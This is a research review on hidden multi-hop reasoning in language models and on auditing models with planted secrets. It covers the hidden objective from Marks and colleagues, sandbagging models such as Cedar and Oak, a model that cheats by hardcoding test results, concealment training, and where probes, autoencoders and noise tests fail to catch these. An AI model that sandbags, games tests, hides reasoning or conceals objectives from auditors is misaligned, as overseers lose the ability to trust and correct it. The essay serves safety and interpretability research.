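The simplest test is a question that requires two facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. A correct answer proves little if the model may have seen the two facts combined in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing down the intermediate step, but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

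*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry. Models that knew both facts combined them reliably when the second step resembled combinations from training, and failed when it did not. A plausible reason is that the model may work out the intermediate name in a middle layer but store the next fact in an early layer, which has already run by then. The paper proposes a looped transformer as a remedy, since it passes through the same layers again.

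Models trained from scratch develop the ability to combine facts without writing out the steps late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), nearly every model recalled a person's birth year with at least 99.1% accuracy, but most were close to random guessing when the answer required going through another person. Only the transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage.

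Commercial models do better. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), tested them on real facts in new combinations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If Gemini's accuracy kept falling by the same factor with each added step, it would get fewer than 1% of ten-step questions right.

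Later models have overtaken this extrapolation. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote 24 prompts, sent each to both models at least 20 times, and told them to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time. One question starts from Einstein's birth city and goes to the longest river through it, the last national capital downstream, the inventor after whom that capital's airport is named, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally the element with that atomic number. Subramani also asked shorter versions that gave away the first steps:

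| Starting point | Steps left | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the chain got longer, which suggests that it wasn't just skipping the river and guessing. A model could in principle do that, because few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, but then its accuracy should hardly depend on where the chain starts. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four to five steps for Astra, if some of the facts are fairly rare, and two to three for Sol. The test is informal. Each row repeats a single question 20 or 50 times, so the gap between 62% and 70% means little, and other chains of the same length may be easier or harder. Contamination is unlikely because Subramani made up many of the questions himself.

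### Arithmetic, puzzles and time horizons

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a broader comparison, with 37 benchmarks on which the models had to answer without a written chain of thought. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5, another earlier OpenAI model, on 33 of them. The gains varied widely:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Chained lookups, up to ten steps | 63% | 100% |
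| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra's perfect score on ten-step lookups shows that it can do ten dependent steps on at least some tasks. Its trouble with chains of four to six facts probably comes from having to recall rare facts at the right moment, not only from the number of steps. Sudoku and KenKen are hard in a different way, because many cells constrain each other. A solver has to keep many possibilities open, and one wrong digit spoils the solution. This difficulty fits the inference from the proofs, but the scores don't isolate its cause.

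The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.5 the estimate was 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour. For Astra, the usual method gave 2.5 hours, but the researchers did not trust this figure because Astra had scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and there were too few long tasks on which it might fail. They added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

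*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a guess of 15 to 40 minutes for the model's time horizon without chain of thought. For comparison, it cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which is based on mathematics alone. The paper's researchers had earlier given a median forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The upper end depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks. With different assumptions about the missing tasks, the researchers' central estimates ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. One reader objected that the data support only a lower limit of about 8 minutes, and that Astra might well solve half of all tasks that take two to four hours. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was about a minute and a half.

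A time horizon is also a poor measure of serial depth. A person may need half an hour for a competition problem because they try one approach after another, while a network can try several in parallel or recognise the type of problem at once. Conversely, Subramani estimates that the questions Astra gets wrong would take less than two minutes for someone who knew the relevant facts. A horizon of 30 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra can carry out a half-hour plan without writing it down.

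### Why ability grew faster than depth

Limits that researchers measure today may be temporary, because larger models have more width and depth. The measurements partly support this, since unwritten reasoning improved greatly between model generations, but depth changed much less. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those models may have been shallower than GPT-4.

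Some of the improvement comes from better text prediction, which is measured by perplexity (lower is better). Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes also help. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, models will keep getting better at reasoning without written steps as a side effect of ordinary progress.

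Astra may also use its depth differently, since press reports describe it as a looped transformer. Subramani suspects that looping especially helps with chains of facts because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. It can also pass a whole vector of activations to the next round, which carries far more information than a written token. If this is right, two models of equal depth could differ considerably in how many steps they can chain. The depth figure would still be an upper limit on hidden reasoning, but it would predict little about models well below that limit.

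### Spreading the steps over many tokens

A model that writes a long answer could do a little hidden work at each of thousands of tokens. This adds less depth than it seems to, because later tokens can use a layer's result only in higher layers. A result from layer 30 can influence layer 31 at the next token, but not layer 1. Extra tokens therefore let the model do more work in parallel, but the longest chain of hidden steps still ends at the top layer.

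Researchers used to study this with filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 500 after a question. Fillers carry no information about the problem, so any gain should come from the additional computation. In the tests of Astra, 500 fillers raised its score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%, and ten fillers raised it by 2.1 points. The filler prompts also contained an extra instruction that might have changed how the model approached the task, but the instruction alone can't easily explain why 500 fillers helped more than ten. Fillers made no difference to the lookups, where Astra was already perfect. With ten fillers, its score on a test of strategic scheming fell by 14 points.

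A model might also get around limits on depth by hiding intermediate results in its choice of words, so that a reader sees an ordinary sentence. Under both definitions of depth, such text counts as readable as long as it comes from normal training, so neither definition rules this out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra's written reasoning as less informative than its predecessor's but reports no evidence of hidden results of this kind. It concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

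A memory that stores activations instead of text would remove the limit. If the model could read from the memory, process the contents further and write the results back, the chain of computation could grow each time. Agents that exchanged activations with each other would raise the same problem.

### Parallel search in continuous thoughts

Some experimental models are designed to reason in their activations. The model feeds its final vector, called a continuous thought, back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. Each continuous thought adds the depth of a full pass through the network, so 100 of them multiply the depth by 100 in the table above.

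A continuous thought can also represent several possibilities at once. Take a map of one-way streets and the question of whether there is a route from one crossing to another. A model that reasons in text names one crossing at a time and has to go back when it reaches a dead end. A continuous thought can instead be a sum over every crossing within reach:

$$t_i = \sum_{v \in V_i} \lambda_v\,u_v,$$

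where $V_i$ contains all crossings within $i$ moves of the start, $u_v$ is the direction for crossing $v$, and $\lambda_v$ is its weight. The next pass adds the crossings one move further on. If every crossing has two exits, one vector can represent up to 63 crossings after five moves. Computer scientists call this method breadth-first search.

*MUX* (2026) cites a theorem that a two-layer transformer can solve such problems with as many continuous thoughts as the map's diameter, which is the number of moves between the two crossings furthest apart. With written tokens, the number of steps is on the order of the square of the number of crossings. For a map with 1,000 crossings and a diameter of 10, that means 10 continuous thoughts compared with roughly a million written tokens. The figure for written tokens is only an upper bound, so better methods that use them may exist.

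Training does produce such states in small models. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) compared each continuous thought with the directions for all the points on the map. The thought was clearly more similar to the directions for points within reach than to the others, and most similar to those for points at the edge of the search. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses why this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer. A measure of how strongly the model's attention follows local connections stays bounded during training, so the model keeps giving weight to several routes instead of committing to one too early.

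In these papers, "superposition" means only that one vector represents several search states at once, even if there are at least as many dimensions as possible states. In 1,000 dimensions, each crossing on a map of 500 can have its own direction at right angles to all the others, so a continuous thought could hold many crossings without interference. With more than 1,000 crossings, some directions would have to overlap, and the vector would also be in superposition in the usual sense.

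The usual limit on active features then applies too. If all crossings have equal weight and random directions, 63 of them in 1,000 dimensions cause interference about a quarter as strong as the signal. After ten moves with two exits each, there could be 2,047 crossings, and the interference would exceed the signal. Giving more weight to the edge of the search, as the trained models do, only delays this. Continuous thoughts let a model search deeply with much less computation, but a wide search still needs a vector with more dimensions or a way to drop unpromising routes.

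### What tests of behaviour leave open

The bounds on computation in superposition are asymptotic, and many assume random feature directions, so they might be far off for a real model. Measured accuracy doesn't depend on these bounds, but it doesn't confirm them either. Astra's accuracy may fall with longer chains because of limited depth, interference between features, or too little training on such chains. Checking only the model's answers can't distinguish these causes or show whether the model shares neurons between computations.

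The tests also measure how well a model handles new combinations. A computation that training has rewarded many times may need fewer layers. Sheffield and colleagues mention work in which researchers trained models to do several written steps in a single pass, which leaves the depth limit unchanged but uses the available layers better. Models also combine facts reliably when the second step resembles their training data, which suggests that practice helps. A model that fails at new six-step questions could still carry out a particular six-step procedure it has practised.

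Low scores also don't rule out a small circuit for a single secret rule, and the counting bound doesn't either. If the circuit needs only one or two steps, as the savings rule does, even models far weaker than Astra have enough depth for it, so an auditor would have to look for it directly.

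## Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers test auditing methods by training a secret into a model and having people or AI agents search for it without knowing what it is. The secrets range from a preference for Italian food to deliberate failure on tests of dangerous skills. These audits measure how often current tools find the secret, not whether it shares neurons with other computations, so they provide only indirect evidence about superposition.

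### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which grade answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that then searched for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams in the game used sparse autoencoders to identify the objective by inspecting which latents were active. But they also had other techniques, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. This can reveal things that the model has learned to conceal only when it answers. With four teams and several techniques, it isn't possible to separate what the autoencoders added from what the teams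 learned by questioning the model.

### Success rates by tool

A team of people can audit a model with a planted secret only once, because afterwards they know the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are visible in ordinary answers. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in a particular context.

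The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to the chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor has begun, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
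| The same three techniques without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reading conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. They work because a second language model writes many varied prompts for the agent. Without this help, the agent often neglected the same techniques. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it.

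The effectiveness of tools that read or change activations depended on how the models were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by imitating discreet answers alone or with a method that also penalised confessions. For models trained on documents and imitation, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For those trained on conversations and imitation, the rate stayed at about 34%. For models trained with the penalty, it fell by three to four percentage points.

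Honesty steering lowers these averages. On the first group it scored 11 points below plain chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. If it scored about as far below plain chat elsewhere, the other four tools made little difference on the harder models.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, though they helped with individual secrets. One model criticised proposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose active latents included some for AI governance. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14 runs. Another model secretly cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent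 asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

No internal tool helped with the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, possibly because most of them, including the autoencoder, read activations from 50 general prompts. The favouritism is an AND of two conditions, that the user works at Anthropic and that the user wants feedback. If no prompt meets both, the AND is 0 on all of them, and even a perfect readout would not reveal the favouritism. A trigger that occurs in one of 10,000 texts has a 0.5% chance of appearing among 50. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained by imitation, because it produced users who said they were from Anthropic.

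These success rates are generous because the agent gets ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark also has a secret, so the results don't measure how often an auditor would raise false alarms on models without one.

### The same secret, planted differently

Szablewski and colleagues varied only how they planted a secret and held its strength constant. They trained small models (about one billion parameters) to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each secret and adjusted them until nearly all the models showed the behaviour about equally often when the topic came up.

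Activation oracles identified the secret in 41.1% of tests on these models. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models to imitate the original models' answers. The new models behaved the same way, but the oracles' success rate dropped to 16.3%. The rate was also low, at 10.8%, when the examples of the secret were part of the model's original preference training instead of a separate stage at the end. The order of the training examples hardly mattered, at least for the cake facts.

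Limits on capacity can't explain these differences, since models of the same width had room for the same secret under every method. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a separate final stage makes a secret easy to find because the examples in that stage have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the model. The oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the secret, so they were probably detecting a side effect of training that is present whatever the prompt, rather than a circuit that activates only when its topic comes up.

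The best results also required a comparison with the model from before the secret was planted, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have. Sparse autoencoders produced so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results. The study used harmless secrets and very small models, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. But a high score on one set of planted secrets doesn't guarantee a high score on another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with behaviours that arise on their own.

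### Probes and sparse autoencoders on the same models

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, but someone has to notice the relevant latent among thousands. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on models that sandbag, meaning they perform below their real ability.

One team prepared five models for a second team to audit. Cedar sandbagged, scoring below its ability, on many tests unless its input contained a password, and Oak did so only on a test of hacking skills. The other three were innocent, though two had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and considered Cedar the only one fit for release. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified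 two correctly, one fewer than if they had called all five innocent.

The probes did better than the team that used them. They were trained on statements that a model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, and they were lower when it received its password. The difference remained when Taylor and colleagues compared correct answers only with other correct answers, and wrong answers only with other wrong ones, so the probes weren't just detecting mistakes. But the probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it sandbagged. They also gave high scores to double negatives, which Oak and one innocent model habitually used. The auditors noticed this but could not correct for it, and they gave the probes little weight.

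Taylor and colleagues examined the sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Some of the most active latents in Cedar and Oak were for programming errors, hedging and refusal. One latent, for admitting that information might be wrong, was more active in Cedar on the tests than in ordinary chat. But its activity correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging, and it was not among the most active latents, so a blind auditor might never have looked at it. The original Llama model would also have looked suspicious, because its most active latent on the tests was for refusing unethical requests, although the model refused none. Taylor and colleagues still disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped the auditors.

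On this evidence, the probes have a slight advantage, because they gave a correct warning about Cedar during the blind game. Two guilty models are too few to settle the matter, and the comparison is biased towards the autoencoders, because Taylor and colleagues already knew the answers when they judged them. Labels also helped in a related comparison. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text, and they generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

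An auditor who suspects a particular kind of secret can collect labeled examples. If the secret is unknown, the auditor has nothing to label and still needs a method that works without labels, even if it is less accurate.

### Turning activations into text

Newer tools translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction.

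Agents with this tool outperformed agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data. Most audits still failed. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports a success rate of 12–15%, four to five times that of the alternatives.

Anthropic has also used the tool to find something that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company looked for signs that the model represented its situation as a test without writing that it was one. According to Dubach, such signs appeared in 26% of transcripts from a programming benchmark and under 1% of ordinary conversations.

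A fluent description can still be wrong, because the training directly rewards only a reconstruction that works, not truth. Dubach also points out that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because the tool's first training examples came from a model that had to imagine one.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a tool whose output is easier to check. The tool takes a direction and writes a text that should activate it strongly, and an auditor can run that text through the model to measure whether it does. The texts activated 89% of the autoencoder latents that Feng had kept out of training. They also more often revealed what planted backdoors make a model do than a search through existing texts did. The tool partly solves the problem of rare triggers, because it can write a text that no collection contains,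 but the auditor still needs a direction to start from.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had changed its priorities in line with such results. For years its main aim had been to explain all of a model's mechanisms, but the team found a complete account difficult and translating activations into text more tractable. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Monitors based on these tools already run in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

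Part of Anthropic's reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If written reasoning does become less informative, auditors will have to rely more on activations, but their tools for reading activations still miss most planted secrets in some tests.

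### What an auditor can conclude

The counting bound can't rule out a small secret, and AuditBench gives a sense of how small one can be. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a rank-64 adapter, a restricted change to the weights. In a square weight matrix of width 8,192, such an adapter has about a million parameters, 1.6% of the matrix's 67 million. The behaviour needed at most this many, and the adapter also had to keep the model normal in other respects. The auditing agent still missed many of these secrets.

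A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, as with the object counts in the last layers of the image model. Shi and colleagues arrange claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes. A probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, but a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring how the behaviour changes. For Cedar, an auditor could remove the direction that the probe detects and check whether the test scores rise. Taylor and colleagues propose such experiments for suspicious autoencoder latents.

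Interventions can also mislead, so they need a control. Honesty steering made models in AuditBench admit to faults they didn't have. In the sandbagging game, training on one correct solution restored both guilty models' full performance on the tests where they had deliberately underperformed, but it also raised an innocent model's score on difficult science questions by ten points. An auditor would have to try the same intervention on a model known to be innocent, and ideally also compare it with a random change of the same size.

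A model may still have a secret even if a dictionary shows nothing suspicious. The prompts may not have activated the secret, or the dictionary may lack the right direction, which is a particular risk if it was trained before the secret was planted. Sparse dictionaries also tend to describe dense quantities poorly. And if a model acts on the XOR of two ordinary features but computes it only just before using it, earlier layers will show a latent for each feature but none for the XOR.

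Normal behaviour does not prove that a model hides nothing. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain planted behaviours, even with access to the model's weights. Their proof concerns deliberate planting, not ordinary training.

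Interference might reveal a hidden circuit. A circuit that shares a vector with many other features has used part of its margin for error, so added noise should disturb it sooner. The AND gate from the savings example misfires about once in 5,000 cases with one active input. Adding noise as strong as the interference would raise this to about once in 160, while a gate with the same noise but no interference would misfire only about once in 5,000. But a model's legitimate circuits share space as well, so the test would single out a hidden circuit only if it were more fragile than they are. Thresholds that clean up small errors could make it less fragile.

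Taylor and colleagues tried something close to this after the sandbagging game. They added random noise to the weights, reasoning that it might damage whatever held a model back and so improve its scores. For each test, they divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 where models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two ranges overlapped widely. The ratio also tends to exceed 1 even if the noise does nothing useful, because it uses the best of several noisy results. With added noise, accuracy had roughly doubled in models that sandbagged only because their instructions told them to.

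Noise seems to disrupt planted underperformance slightly more than honest performance, but too inconsistently to show that a model is deliberately underperforming. It is also unclear whether interference contributes to this difference, since a behaviour added late in training could be fragile for other reasons. To test the role of interference, researchers would need to plant the same secret once on shared neurons and once on its own neurons, then compare how much noise it takes to disrupt each version.
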